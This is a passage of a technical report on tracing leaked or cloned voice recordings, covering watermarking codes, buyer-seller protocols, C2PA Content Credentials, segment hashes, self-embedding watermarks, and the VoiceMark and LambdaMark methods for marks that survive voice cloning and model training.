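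The marking assumption is doubtful for speech because an MP3 export or a neural codec can flip a bit on which all the colluders agree. One such error is enough to remove the guilty trio from Nuida's list. Tardos's code does not tolerate erased bits either, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). A later code based on it, by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery, tolerates a limited share of them. Nuida mentions a general way to add similar protection. Such protection normally makes a code longer, so the 25 seconds in the table is a minimum that assumes clean audio.

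*Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), a paper on image watermarks, argues that Tardos's guarantees don't directly apply to marks made by neural networks, because payloads are small and attackers blend whole images instead of choosing individual bits. Its method gives each user a long list of numbers, which acts as a direction nearly perpendicular to every other user's. When K users average their copies, each user's direction remains in the result with a relative strength of 1/√K, or 71% for two users and 50% for four. Latent-Mark already marks speech with a secret direction, so a similar approach may be possible for audio.

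### Showing that the contractor did not leak the copy

Even if the mark is read correctly, the client has a good defence, because the contractor made every marked copy and could have leaked the client's. Choi, Sakurai and Park note that a dishonest seller might do this to claim money from an innocent buyer. *An efficient and anonymous buyer-seller watermarking protocol* calls this the customer's right problem.

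Buyer-seller protocols address it by ensuring that the seller never has the buyer's finished copy. Nasir Memon and Ping Wah Wong published an influential one in 2001. Applied to a voice recording, it would work as follows:

1. The client asks a certification authority, which both sides trust, for a watermark. The authority generates a random one, encrypts it so that only the client can decrypt it, and signs the result.
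2. The client sends the encrypted watermark to the contractor, who checks the signature.
3. The contractor adds a mark of its own that identifies the sale, then encrypts the recording with the client's public key. It shuffles the encrypted watermark into a secret order and combines it with the encrypted recording.
4. The client decrypts the result and gets a marked recording. It cannot easily remove the watermark because it doesn't know the order.

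The third step requires homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a copy leaks, the contractor's own mark shows which sale it came from. The contractor then gives an arbiter the copy, the encrypted watermark and the secret order. The arbiter gets the decrypted watermark from the client and checks the copy for it. If it is there, the contractor has a strong answer to the accusation, because the contractor never saw that watermark.

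The original protocol did not tie the watermark to a particular recording, so a contractor who recovered the watermark from a leaked copy could have inserted it into a more valuable file. *An efficient and anonymous buyer-seller watermarking protocol* offers a fix. The contractor could also conspire with the certification authority, and some later protocols try to do without a trusted third party.

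The encryption is a serious obstacle for speech. Adding a ready-made watermark to encrypted audio is fairly simple, but AudioSeal generates its watermark with a neural network, which would be very slow to run on encrypted data. Encryption also makes the file much larger. With Paillier encryption, a common homomorphic method, and a 2,048-bit key, each audio sample becomes a 512-byte number. The ten-minute narration at 48 kHz would grow from 86 megabytes to about 15 gigabytes, although packing several samples into each number can reduce this.

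In a simpler arrangement, an independent service would receive the unmarked recording, watermark each client's copy with a key that only the service holds, and send the copy directly to that client. The contractor would never have the marked copies or the means to make them. A client could still claim that the service leaked the file, but a company with no stake in the dispute would have little reason to leak it.

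## Content Credentials: signed records of origin and edits

A watermark holds only a few bits, so the contractor has to keep a list of what each code means. A signed record can hold a file's whole history, including which program produced it, when, and what other programs did to it later. Content Credentials, the C2PA standard for such records, cover WAV, MP3 and AIFF audio, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). C2PA (2026) published the specification for version 2.3 in January, and the current version, 2.4, dates from April 2026.

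### How a program builds a manifest

Suppose the contractor exports the ten-minute narration as a WAV file from a program that supports the standard. The program first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA defines about 20 standard kinds and requires two in every manifest. One lists actions, such as creating or editing the recording, and the other contains a hash of the file. A program can also add custom assertions, such as one with a contract number.

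C2PA calls the file's hash a hard binding. In the simplest method, the program hashes every byte except those in a listed range. That range has to include the manifest, because the program can't finish the manifest until it has calculated the hash. A WAV file holds the manifest in its own block next to the audio, while an MP3 holds it in the ID3 tag, along with the title and the performer's name. The standard also allows one manifest for a collection of files, and C2PA gives the folders of an AI training set as an example. A firm that delivers thousands of recordings could use this to sign a whole delivery at once.

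Next, the program writes a claim, a short document that lists every assertion with a hash of its contents, and then signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature using the matching public key, which comes with a certificate that links the key to a named signer.

If someone changes a single sample of the narration, the audio no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If they replace that hash too, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they then correct the claim, the signature fails, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

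When a recording builds on earlier files, the manifest lists them as ingredients, which C2PA divides into three types. A full narration is the parent of a trimmed version, a narration included in a podcast episode is a component, and a prompt typed into a speech generator is an input. The program should copy any manifests it finds in these ingredients into the new file, so that a file can accumulate a history as it moves between programs. It also records whether those manifests passed its checks.

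### One delivery, three programs

The client receives the signed WAV file and cuts the first four seconds in an editor that supports the standard. Because the audio has changed, the editor has to write a complete new manifest with a new hash. C2PA's shorter "update" manifest is for changes that leave the audio alone, such as an added note. The new manifest lists the contractor's file as the parent, and the contractor's manifest stays in the file. The client then exports the result as an MP3 from a program that doesn't support the standard.

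| File | Manifests inside | What a checking program reports |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered WAV | The contractor's | Signature valid and hash correct, with the action "created" |
| Trimmed WAV | The contractor's and the editor's | Editor's signature valid and hash correct, with the contractor's file as parent |
| Exported MP3 | None | No Content Credentials found |
| Exported MP3, if the program copies old metadata across | Both, but neither fits the new file | Invalid, because the hash does not match |

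For the trimmed file, a checking program can compare the audio only with the newest manifest. It can still verify the contractor's signature, but the hash in the contractor's manifest was computed from the full narration, which the file no longer contains. The contractor still has the full narration and can compare its hash with the one in the older manifest. If they match, that manifest belongs to this delivery. The link between the delivery and the trimmed audio still depends on the editor's record.

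Every manifest also has a unique identifier, so a contractor who signs a separate manifest for each client could tell from the trimmed file whose copy it was, without changing the sound. The client could remove some of the contractor's assertions, such as one with the narrator's name, because the standard allows this when a file becomes an ingredient. But software that follows the specification must record each removal and keep the list of actions and the file's hash.

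The MP3 export ends the history. A checking program returns the same result for a file that lost its manifest as for one that never had one. If the client later signs the MP3 in another program, a new history begins, possibly without mentioning the contractor. C2PA accepts that histories can be incomplete and argues that people can still trust such a file based on who signed it last. That may be enough for a viewer who wants to know which broadcaster published a clip, but a contractor needs the missing part of the history.

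### Deepdub's signed deliveries

Deepdub, a company that dubs video with synthetic voices, already signs some of the files it delivers. It uses the manifests to disclose that AI was used, which customers may have to prove to a broadcaster or regulator. A human narrator would declare something different but face many of the same practical problems.

According to *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a page of Deepdub's technical documentation, exported dubbed MP4 videos and WAV files carry a manifest, but subtitles, ZIP archives of WAV files, and AAF packages, which transfer an editing project between programs, do not. Speech from the company's text-to-speech service also lacks a manifest, and is streamed in formats that often have nowhere to put one. A customer who wants to keep editing the dialogue may therefore receive it without a manifest.

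Deepdub signs files automatically but describes the signing as "best-effort". If signing fails, it delivers the file unsigned instead of failing the job, and it tells customers to check each file. A contractor who relies on manifests should run the same check before delivery and keep the result. Otherwise, the contractor can't later show that a file without a manifest ever had one.

The manifest in a dubbed file names the signer as "Deepdub Provenance Service", classifies the file as partly AI-modified, and lists the affected components, typically audio and voice. Deepdub leaves out the customer's account, the project and the version of the model. This protects the customer's privacy, but the manifest in a leaked file would not identify the customer.

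Customers can upload a file to Deepdub's verification service. For an intact signed file, the response shows that a manifest is present and its signature is valid, and repeats the classification and components. For a file without a manifest, the field `c2pa_present` is false and the detail is "No C2PA manifest found". Deepdub does not treat this as an error, because a file may legitimately be unsigned. The response also has watermark fields, which are reserved for future use.

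Other verification tools can read Deepdub's manifests but report the signer as untrusted, because Deepdub signs with its own certificate, which is not yet on C2PA's public trust list. A contractor that made its own certificate would get the same result. In C2PA's terms, the manifest is "valid", meaning nobody has tampered with it or the audio, but not "trusted", which also requires a signer on the list.

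### What the signature vouches for

Since version 2.0 of the standard (January 2024), the trust list has been intended for certificates issued to hardware and software. A "trusted" result therefore identifies the recording program or device, not the narrator who used it.

The C2PA specification also distinguishes assertions the signer vouches for from those the program gathered elsewhere. Information a person types in belongs to the second group. If a narrator enters her name and the client's name when exporting a file, the signature shows that nobody has changed the names since, but the signer does not vouch for them. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye and Dixon (2025) describe how identity moved from the core standard to a separate framework from the Creator Assertions Working Group.

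The same framework covers consent to AI training. C2PA dropped its own assertion on training and data mining in version 2.0, and in January 2026 it clarified that its specification has no standard assertion on the subject. A contractor who wants to attach a "no training" notice therefore needs the separate framework or a custom assertion. Neither would stop a training program from reading the audio, but a notice inside the file could make it harder for a client to claim not to have known about the restriction.

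A signature doesn't make a statement true, and as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, it can't reveal events that nobody recorded. A client could delete the contractor's manifest and sign the narration as its own work, and the new manifest would pass every cryptographic check.

The contractor could answer such a claim with an earlier signing date. The standard recommends a trusted time-stamp, in which an outside service certifies that the signature existed at a particular time. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. A contractor who signs offline can add a time-stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid.

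*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of the standard, found that these time-stamps are not secure. The signature protects the claim, and the time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Someone can therefore replace it, and programs that check the file will display the new date without a warning. An honest time-stamping service certifies only the current time, so the replacement should be later than the original. A client could use this to make the contractor's record look newer than its own. The contractor can protect itself by keeping a copy of the signed file with the original time-stamp.

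Golaszewski and colleagues also found problems with the other parts of the manifest:

- Signing software can leave some of a file's metadata out of the hash. They changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking program displayed the false location without objecting. The title or rights notice in an MP3 would be equally exposed if the signing program left it out of the hash.
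- Checking programs don't have to look for revoked certificates. Nikon revoked the certificate of one of its cameras in November 2025, after a photographer had used the camera to sign an AI-generated image. More than six months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool called it invalid.
- An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

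They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. Their examples are all images, though the same rules on time-stamps and certificates apply to audio.

This advice is a little too broad for a contractor. None of these examples shows someone changing a file's protected content under another person's signature without misusing a signing key. A manifest can therefore still be good evidence of which recording the contractor signed. The date and the signer's identity need other support, such as delivery emails and a separate time-stamp.

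### How manifests get lost

Deepdub warns customers that re-encoding a delivered file or moving its audio into a different type of file discards the manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), credentials are opt-in and most upload paths strip them.

According to C2PA, LinkedIn and YouTube display Content Credentials, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. But a label on a platform's page doesn't guarantee that downloaded audio includes the manifest. A contractor can test this by uploading a signed recording, downloading it and running a checking program on the downloaded file. The result applies only to that platform and file type, and may change whenever the platform changes its processing.

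Adoption figures depend on what one counts. In June 2025, C2PA opened a programme to certify products that follow the standard, and by 14 May 2026 it had certified 54 products from 31 companies. C2PA has more than 6,000 members and affiliates, which it says have live applications of the standard. A contractor can't infer much about a particular client from either number, because a single piece of software that doesn't support the standard can end the record.

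A missing manifest therefore proves nothing about the client's intentions. The contractor could make it stronger evidence by adding a term to the agreement that requires clients to use software that keeps manifests. Even then, a file without its manifest would show at most that someone had broken this rule, not who.

### The privacy objection and the recovery of lost manifests

Kaye and Dixon point out that a missing manifest can itself make people distrust a file. C2PA's guidance supports their concern, since it advises readers to treat content with missing credentials cautiously. People could doubt a narrator's genuine recordings because her software doesn't support the standard.

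Kaye and Dixon are also concerned about what a manifest can reveal. It may contain a precise location and details about the creator, and not all creators want to be identifiable. A narrator who records at home, for example, has reason to leave out the location. The standard lets creators opt in and allows sensitive details to be removed, but Kaye and Dixon warn that individual products could override these protections. They note that C2PA recognises, in its own study of possible harms, that people could lose control of their personal information.

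They also count stripping and forgery among the standard's technical hurdles. C2PA's remedy for stripping is what it calls a durable Content Credential, which combines the manifest with a watermark or an acoustic fingerprint. For the narration, it would work as follows:

1. The contractor embeds a watermark that contains an identifier, or registers a fingerprint of the recording.
2. It records this in the manifest and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. The repository doesn't need the audio.
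3. Someone finds an MP3 of the narration without a manifest. Their software reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint.
4. The software sends the result to the repository's look-up service, which returns the manifest.

Recovering the manifest restores the history up to signing, but not the steps after it. The hash in the manifest matches only the original WAV file, so it can't confirm that the MP3 is a faithful copy. The link between the two files is only as reliable as the watermark or fingerprint, and C2PA forbids using either in place of the hash.

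Recovery also fails if the watermark cannot be read, and AudioSeal's 16 bits are too few to give every manifest in an industry-wide repository its own number. The person who finds the file must also know which repository to search. C2PA can list the look-up service for a particular watermark, but in September 2025 it described decentralised look-up as still under discussion.

Using a watermark and a manifest together can also reveal conflicting claims about a recording's source. The manifest's signature and the watermark are checked independently, so if a client strips the narration's manifest and signs the file as its own, both checks succeed but point to different sources. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends treating such a disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate. A contractor who finds a signed copy of their work should therefore run both checks.

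### Hashes as evidence of alteration

A contractor can use hashes without adopting the C2PA standard. Suppose a client publishes the narration with a word missing and says that the contractor delivered it that way. If the contractor calculated a hash before delivery and deposited it with a time-stamping service or another independent party, it can prove which file it had at the time. Including the deposited hash in the delivery email also lets the client confirm on arrival that the file matches. A hash that the contractor kept to itself would prove little, because the contractor could have calculated it from any file at any time.

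If the published file has a different hash, the hash doesn't show what changed. The client may have cut a word or only corrected the title in the file's metadata. The contractor can rule out metadata edits as the cause by also depositing a hash of the audio samples alone.

To show where a change occurred, the contractor can divide the recording into short segments and hash each one. With one-second segments, the ten-minute narration needs 600 hashes, which take up about 19 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. If someone replaces a word, only the one or two segments that contain it will fail the check, but deleting a word shifts the audio after it, so every later segment fails too. The checking program then has to search for where the remaining segments match again.

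A contractor that still has the original can find the change without segment hashes. It can show that the original matches the deposited hash, then line up the two recordings and compare them. Segment hashes are more useful to someone without the original, such as a broadcaster that received the narration from the client. The contractor could give the broadcaster the list of hashes, or include it in the manifest as a custom assertion, without handing over another copy of the recording.

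### Speech that contains a copy of itself

Hashes can't restore a missing word, but a watermark that hides a compressed copy of the speech inside the recording can restore it approximately. *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (Özer, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this method. It built on *A Training-Free Proactive Defense Against Partial Speech Manipulation via Self-Embedding Steganography* (2026), which did the same with a single codec, SNAC.

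Earlier versions of this idea relied on conventional speech codecs that needed at least 2.4 kilobits per second. Neural codecs can erase other watermarks, but they help here because they can describe speech in under 1 kilobit per second.

The software first compresses the speech with a neural codec. It then writes the compressed version into the least significant bit of each audio sample, the one that changes the sample's value by the smallest possible step. At 16,000 samples per second, this gives 16,000 bits of space per second. SNAC needs 980 bits for each second of speech, and the software adds a 64-bit marker to show where each copy begins. The number of copies that fit is therefore

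16,000 / (980 + 64) ≈ 15.3

or 15 complete copies for a one-second clip. To check a file, the software reads all the copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. An edit that damages a few of them therefore doesn't matter. The codec turns the result back into speech, and the software compares this reconstruction with the audio in the file. Places where the two differ may have been altered. The reconstruction also provides an approximate version of what the speaker originally said there.

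Özer and colleagues tested the method on 1,480 short recordings. They replaced words with other recordings of the same speaker or with cloned speech, deleted words, and inserted new ones. The software recovered the hidden copy without errors in every case. The watermark did not change the measured sound quality, even when it used four bits of each sample instead of one.

Detecting the edits was much harder. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software misses the same share of altered files as it wrongly flags among unaltered ones. It also gives a score for locating the edit, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The results are for one hidden bit per sample.

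| Codec | Error rate, all edits | Error rate, deletions | Localisation, all edits | Localisation, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemantiCodec | 14.5% | 17.5% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| SNAC | 15.2% | 18.6% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| TAAE | 32.1% | 36.2% | 0.79 | 0.61 |

With the two better codecs, the software would thus misjudge about 15 of 100 altered files and about 15 of 100 unaltered ones. When Özer and colleagues hid segment hashes in the same bits instead, the error rate was close to zero, and the localisation score was above 0.999 for every kind of edit. A hash either matches or doesn't, but a neural codec's reconstruction always differs somewhat from the original, so the software needs a threshold for how much difference is suspicious.

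Deletions are the hardest edits to detect because they add no foreign sound, and the software partly hides the gap when it stretches the two versions to line them up. AudioSeal's sample-by-sample scores are also poor at revealing cuts. With a self-embedding watermark, though, a person can hear the missing word in the reconstruction even if the software hasn't flagged the cut.

The restored speech is good enough for checking what was said, but not for replacing a studio take. It scored between 1.63 and 1.75 out of 4.64 on PESQ. Özer and colleagues describe it as fully intelligible, with the speaker still recognisable, but they do not report a listening test. A practical design could store both hashes and compressed speech, as some earlier systems did, using the hashes to find changes and the compressed speech to restore the altered parts.

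### Why re-encoding defeats these methods

Özer and colleagues obtained all these results under ideal conditions, without compression or added noise, because they wanted to measure the best performance the method could achieve.

MP3 encoding doesn't preserve the least significant bit of a sample, since nobody can hear it. After encoding and decoding, most samples have slightly different values, and their lowest bits are effectively random. A majority vote doesn't help, because the majority of 15 random bits is also random. Segment hashes would correctly show that every segment has changed, but they couldn't distinguish an innocent MP3 export from a rewritten script.

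Much gentler processing has the same effect. If an editor lowers the volume by a tenth, a sample value of 1,006 becomes 905 after rounding, and its lowest bit flips from 0 to 1. Converting a 24-bit studio recording to 16 bits removes the lowest eight bits of every sample. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes the same weakness in images, where even mild lossy compression can corrupt the hidden recovery data.

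Trimming causes a different problem. If the software hides a description of the entire ten-minute narration at 16 kHz, each copy takes up about 37 seconds of audio, so a 30-second excerpt can't contain a complete one. The contractor could treat every second as a separate recording, but then all 15 copies of a word would lie in the same second as the word, so replacing that second would destroy them all. *Beyond Detection* calls the loss of content together with its recovery data the coincidence problem.

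Özer and colleagues plan to work on semi-fragile watermarks, which should survive ordinary processing but break when someone changes the content. Until these exist for restorable speech, the method suits files that should stay unchanged, such as an archived WAV master.

A client who knows the method could also defeat it. The published version has no secret key, so the client could change a sentence and use the same software to hide a new copy that matches the altered speech. The file would then pass the check. A hash that the contractor deposited with someone else before delivery would still expose the change, because the client can't alter that hash.

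## VoiceMark and LambdaMark: watermarks meant to outlast voice cloning and model training

Hashes, manifests and hidden copies of the speech all describe a particular recording. They can't trace new speech that a program generates in the narrator's voice, because that speech contains no part of the contractor's file. A watermark might still leave a trace, but it would have to survive either voice cloning or model training, which are quite different processes.

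Zero-shot cloning doesn't change the model, so the watermark has to pass from the voice sample into the output in a single step. In training, a developer adjusts the model until it can imitate a set of recordings. Fine-tuning does the same to an existing model with a smaller set. In both cases, the model has to learn the watermark along with the voice, and the contractor has to look for it in speech the model generates later.

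### How VoiceMark passes through a cloning model

A zero-shot cloning model discards nearly everything in the sample except the voice. Its output has different words, length and pace, so a watermark tied to the original waveform is unlikely to survive. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the watermark into the features that the model must copy for the clone to sound like the speaker.

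VoiceMark uses SpeechTokenizer, the eight-level neural codec that NeuMark also uses. The first level mostly holds the words, and the other seven hold the speaker's timbre, pitch and manner of speaking. VoiceMark leaves the first level unchanged and alters the other seven according to a 16-bit code, and the codec then generates the marked speech from the result. To read the code from a suspect clip, the detector subtracts the first level and searches what remains across the whole clip, because cloning may preserve the watermark in only some parts.

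The developers trained VoiceMark by simulating the damage that cloning does, without using a cloning model. They cut the marked speech into pieces a twentieth of a second long and shuffled them, which destroys the words but keeps the voice. They also replaced some pieces with the unmarked original, silenced others, and passed the audio through EnCodec. Without this simulated damage in training, bit accuracy after cloning with the CosyVoice model fell from 96% to 63%.

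The main test used 4,600 clips from 150 speakers and three cloning models. Li, Wu and colleagues also compared the code they read from each clip with 100 candidates, one correct and 99 random, and counted the attribution as wrong if the closest candidate was not the correct one.

| Processing | VoiceMark, bit accuracy | VoiceMark, wrong attribution | AudioSeal, bit accuracy | AudioSeal, wrong attribution |
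|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 96.4% | 11.2% | 50.8% | 97.9% |
| F5-TTS | 97.9% | 7.0% | 51.3% | 97.7% |
| MaskGCT | 95.7% | 14.1% | 50.6% | 97.3% |
| EnCodec | 98.5% | 4.4% | 93.6% | 5.2% |
| MP3 | 97.3% | 10.2% | 100% | 0% |
| White noise | 96.5% | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |

WavMark and Timbre Watermarking did no better than AudioSeal after cloning, with bit accuracies between 50% and 54%. Of the four watermarks, only VoiceMark survived cloning. But it is worse than AudioSeal at the more ordinary task of tracing a leaked MP3 to a client, and would identify the wrong client about one time in ten.

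Wrong attributions are more common than the bit accuracy suggests. If bit errors were independent, an accuracy of 96.4% would lead to a wrong match or a tie in about 4% of clips, not 11%. This is probably because VoiceMark reads its code as four digits, each worth four bits. One misread digit changes about two bits on average, so errors occur in groups and move the reading closer to someone else's code. A contractor could reduce the problem by using fewer codes and choosing ones that differ in all four digits.

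The test also assumed that the right code was among the candidates. If a clone were made from an unmarked recording, such as an old interview, one code would still be the closest match, and the contractor might wrongly accuse the client assigned that code. VoiceMark's detector estimates which moments of a clip carry a watermark, which should help rule out such clips, but Li, Wu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for unmarked speech.

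### The cost in sound quality

VoiceMark regenerates the whole recording, which changes it much more than adding a faint signal would. Its marked speech scored 2.20 on the PESQ quality measure, compared with 4.32 for AudioSeal. As with NeuMark, most of the loss comes from SpeechTokenizer, which scored only 2.58 without any watermark. The gap was smaller in a listening test, where 15 people rated how similar each clip was to the original on a scale from 1 to 5. VoiceMark scored 4.25, AudioSeal 4.67 and SpeechTokenizer alone 4.63.

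A similarity of 4.25 is probably too low for paid studio narration, but it may be good enough for the samples on a narrator's website, which anyone can download and feed to a cloning model. The contractor could mark those samples with VoiceMark and deliver client work with a less intrusive watermark, though the client work would then have no protection against zero-shot cloning.

### Watermarks that a model learns

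Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on marked recordings reproduces it in new output. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to image research, where slightly changing some training pictures let their owner test whether a classifier had learned from them.

A watermark's radioactivity, meaning its ability to carry over into the output of models trained on marked recordings, depends on repetition. A speech generator learns what its training recordings have in common, such as a narrator's timbre or the sound of her microphone. If every recording also contains the same faint pattern, the model tends to learn it as part of the voice. A watermark that takes a different form in every clip, as AudioSeal's does, is more like random noise, and the model tends to average it away.

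A watermark as simple as an echo can survive model training. In *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024) added one echo to every clip in collections of drumming, guitar playing and singing. The echo followed the original sound by one to two thousandths of a second, too soon for a listener to hear it separately. The researchers then trained three kinds of model on the clips, and all three produced music with an echo at the same delay. A standard calculation reveals such an echo as a peak.

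An echo can carry very little information. Delays from 50 to 100 samples allow only 51 possible marks, or less than six bits. The echo was weaker when Tralie and colleagues fine-tuned a model already trained on clean music, which is the more realistic case. Randomly shifting the pitch of the training recordings, a common way to add variety, also weakened it, because this changes the delay.

Epple and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the music generator MusicGen on clean clips and another on a set in which half the clips carried an AudioSeal watermark. They then tested whether AudioSeal's detector could tell the two models' outputs apart. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the detector scores an output of the watermark-trained model higher than one of the clean model. The AUC was 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. Watermarking each clip 50 times raised the AUC to 0.71 but ruined the sound.

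The codec was the main obstacle to making the watermark radioactive. MusicGen learns from EnCodec's encoding of the music rather than from the waveform, and the version of EnCodec it uses had already removed most of the watermark before training began.

### Speech watermarks built for training

Timbre Watermarking was an early attempt to make a speech watermark that survives voice cloning. In *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the watermark to survive steps that many cloning systems share, such as normalising the volume, discarding phase (the exact timing of each wave) and rebuilding the waveform from a spectrogram. They designed it for systems that train on the victim's voice, which helps explain why it fails with the newer zero-shot models.

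*AudioMarkNet* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) takes a narrower approach. It supports only the 11 speakers it was trained on, according to Li, Hu and colleagues, who developed the rival LambdaMark. A contractor with a changing roster of narrators could hardly use it. Li, Hu and colleagues also report that AudioMarkNet's developers used only one speech generator, YourTTS, to test whether the watermark carries over into the speech of a model trained on marked recordings. When Li, Hu and colleagues ran their own comparison, they detected the watermark in every clip from a fine-tuned YourTTS but in none from two other models.

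### LambdaMark's constant shift

LambdaMark applies the principle of repetition directly. It uses Dasheng, a neural network that summarises audio 25 times a second as a list of 768 numbers. These numbers describe what the sound is like, for example its phonetic content and timbre, instead of the exact wave. LambdaMark then shifts every list in the recording in the same direction:

marked list = z + α × r × f

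Here z is the original list for one moment, r is the average size of the lists in that recording, and α sets the strength. The direction f depends only on the code, so every recording with the same code gets a shift in the same direction, scaled by its own r. A second network, Semantic Vocoder, generates the marked speech from the shifted lists.

The detector summarises a suspect clip with Dasheng and averages the lists over time. Much of the speech cancels out in the average because it varies from moment to moment, while the constant shift remains. Because the shift doesn't depend on the words, the detector can look for it in sentences the narrator never spoke.

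Li, Hu and colleagues marked 2,500 clips with a 32-bit code, fine-tuned three models on them and generated 100 clips from each. They did this with audiobook speech from LibriSpeech and again with VCTK, a collection of 110 speakers that they had not used to train the watermark. "Full" fine-tuning in the table updates the main model, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights, which requires less computing power.

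| Fine-tuned model | LibriSpeech, clips detected | LibriSpeech, bits correct | VCTK, clips detected | VCTK, bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS, full | 99% | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| SemanticVocoder, full | 100% | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| SemanticVocoder, LoRA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| AudioLDM2, full | 89% | 82% | 96% | 81% |
| AudioLDM2, LoRA | 69% | 74% | 83% | 70% |

The detector raised no false alarms on clips from models without this fine-tuning. Each test had 100 such clips, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

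The near-perfect results for SemanticVocoder are the least informative, because LambdaMark uses the same network to generate the marked speech, and that network works from exactly the description that LambdaMark shifts. AudioLDM2 is a general sound generator that works differently, so its lower figures are stronger evidence that the watermark can spread. YourTTS is the closest of the three to a contractor's problem, since it generates speech in a chosen voice.

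The watermark also survived some processing of the generated speech. For YourTTS fine-tuned on VCTK, the detector found the watermark in 93% of clips on average after common edits such as noise, filtering and echo. HarmonicAttack is a program that learns to remove watermarks by training on pairs of marked and unmarked recordings. After this attack, the detector found the watermark in every clip but read only 71% of the bits.

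### Reading a client's code from generated speech

If the contractor finds the watermark, the model probably learned from marked recordings. To know whose copy the developer used, the contractor also needs to read the code, which is much harder to do from a single clip. At 87% bit accuracy, only about 1% of 32-bit codes would be entirely correct, assuming independent errors.

At 70% accuracy, a typical reading matches the true code in 22 or 23 of the 32 places. A random reading matches any one client's code in at least 23 places about 1% of the time. A contractor with a single suspect may tolerate that risk, but with 200 clients, a random reading has an 87% chance of matching at least one client's code in at least 23 places.

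The contractor can usually generate more clips and take a majority vote on each bit. If the errors are random, a vote over 100 clips would correct nearly all of them, even at 70% accuracy. If the model has learned some bits wrongly, the same errors will appear in every clip and voting won't help. The averages published for LambdaMark don't show which kind of error occurred, so a contractor who wants to use it for tracing would have to fine-tune a model and check.

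### Generators that work on codebook entries

Li, Hu and colleagues found a serious weakness when they tested Spark-TTS, a generator of this kind. Even with a stronger watermark, which can harm the sound, they recovered only 74% of the bits, probably because the rounding removes part of the shift before the model can learn it. That is still well above chance. Many current speech generators work on such entries, so a contractor's results may be closer to this one than to those for YourTTS.

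Compressing recordings before training is also a risk, because a developer who does this to save space would weaken the watermark unintentionally. When Li, Hu and colleagues passed marked LibriSpeech clips through EnCodec, they could still detect the watermark in 70% of them but read only 54% of the bits. In a test with MP3, OGG and Opus, they detected it in 75% of clips.

### Why a client might reject the marked files

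LambdaMark's output is sampled at 24 kHz. A client who ordered 48 kHz files can convert them, but this can't restore anything above 12 kHz. Dasheng takes in audio at only 16 kHz, so Semantic Vocoder has to generate everything between 8 and 12 kHz without the original audio from that range. The contractor can't add LambdaMark's watermark to the full-quality recording, as they could with AudioSeal's, because it is a property of the newly generated speech rather than a separate signal.

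A program that scores speech without using the original recording rated LambdaMark's files slightly above AudioSeal's (4.66 against 4.49 out of 5), but one that compares the files with the original rated them lower (4.44 against 4.94). The speech therefore sounds clean but differs from what the narrator recorded. Automatic transcripts of LambdaMark's files also differed more from the original text, although mostly in punctuation.

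A client who buys human speech to train a model may object because the marked files are machine-generated versions of a human performance. An agreement for "original recordings" might not cover them. The contractor would have to disclose the processing, which would also tell the client that the files are marked.

### One contractor's share of a training set

In all of LambdaMark's training tests, every clip used for fine-tuning carried the watermark. When Li, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of clips to 100, the detector still recognised 99% of the clips generated by YourTTS and 59% of those generated by AudioLDM2. A small set of watermarked clips can therefore be enough when the model is fine-tuned on nothing else, but the tests don't show whether it would be enough if those clips were only a small share of the fine-tuning data.

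The contractor's share of the training data is likely to matter more. A developer who fine-tunes a model to imitate one narrator may use only that narrator's files, and LambdaMark's results apply fairly well to that case. They apply less clearly when a developer buys speech from hundreds of suppliers. Ten hours of narration in a 10,000-hour training set, for example, would put the contractor's watermark in only 0.1% of the audio.

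The closest evidence comes from music. Epple and colleagues added a steady, plainly audible 440 Hz tone to 1%, 10% or 50% of the clips on which they fine-tuned MusicGen. The AUC was 0.78 when half of the clips had the tone, 0.68 when a tenth did, and still above chance at 1%. An inaudible watermark in speech would probably fade sooner, and nobody in these studies tested a share as low as 0.1%.

A watermark might survive training even when few of the training recordings carry it, because a speech generator can speak in a particular voice. If the generator learns the watermark as a feature of the narrator's voice, the share that matters is the share of that narrator's recordings that are marked. In a small experiment with a similar approach, Tralie and colleagues added one echo to men's singing and another to women's. The trained model tended to add the matching echo when it processed a new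 man's or woman's voice. A contractor should therefore test a suspect model by asking for the narrator's own voice.

The sample used for that test has to be unmarked. Epple and colleagues prompted their models with music that contained the tone, and even the model trained on clean clips sometimes continued it. Similarly, if a contractor prompts a speech model with a marked recording, a watermark in the output may have come from the prompt rather than the training data.

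The contractor can't control the prompt used to make a third party's clip, so a watermark in a clip found online could mean that someone trained a model on the narration or used part of it as a cloning sample. Either way, the code would at best identify the client's copy.

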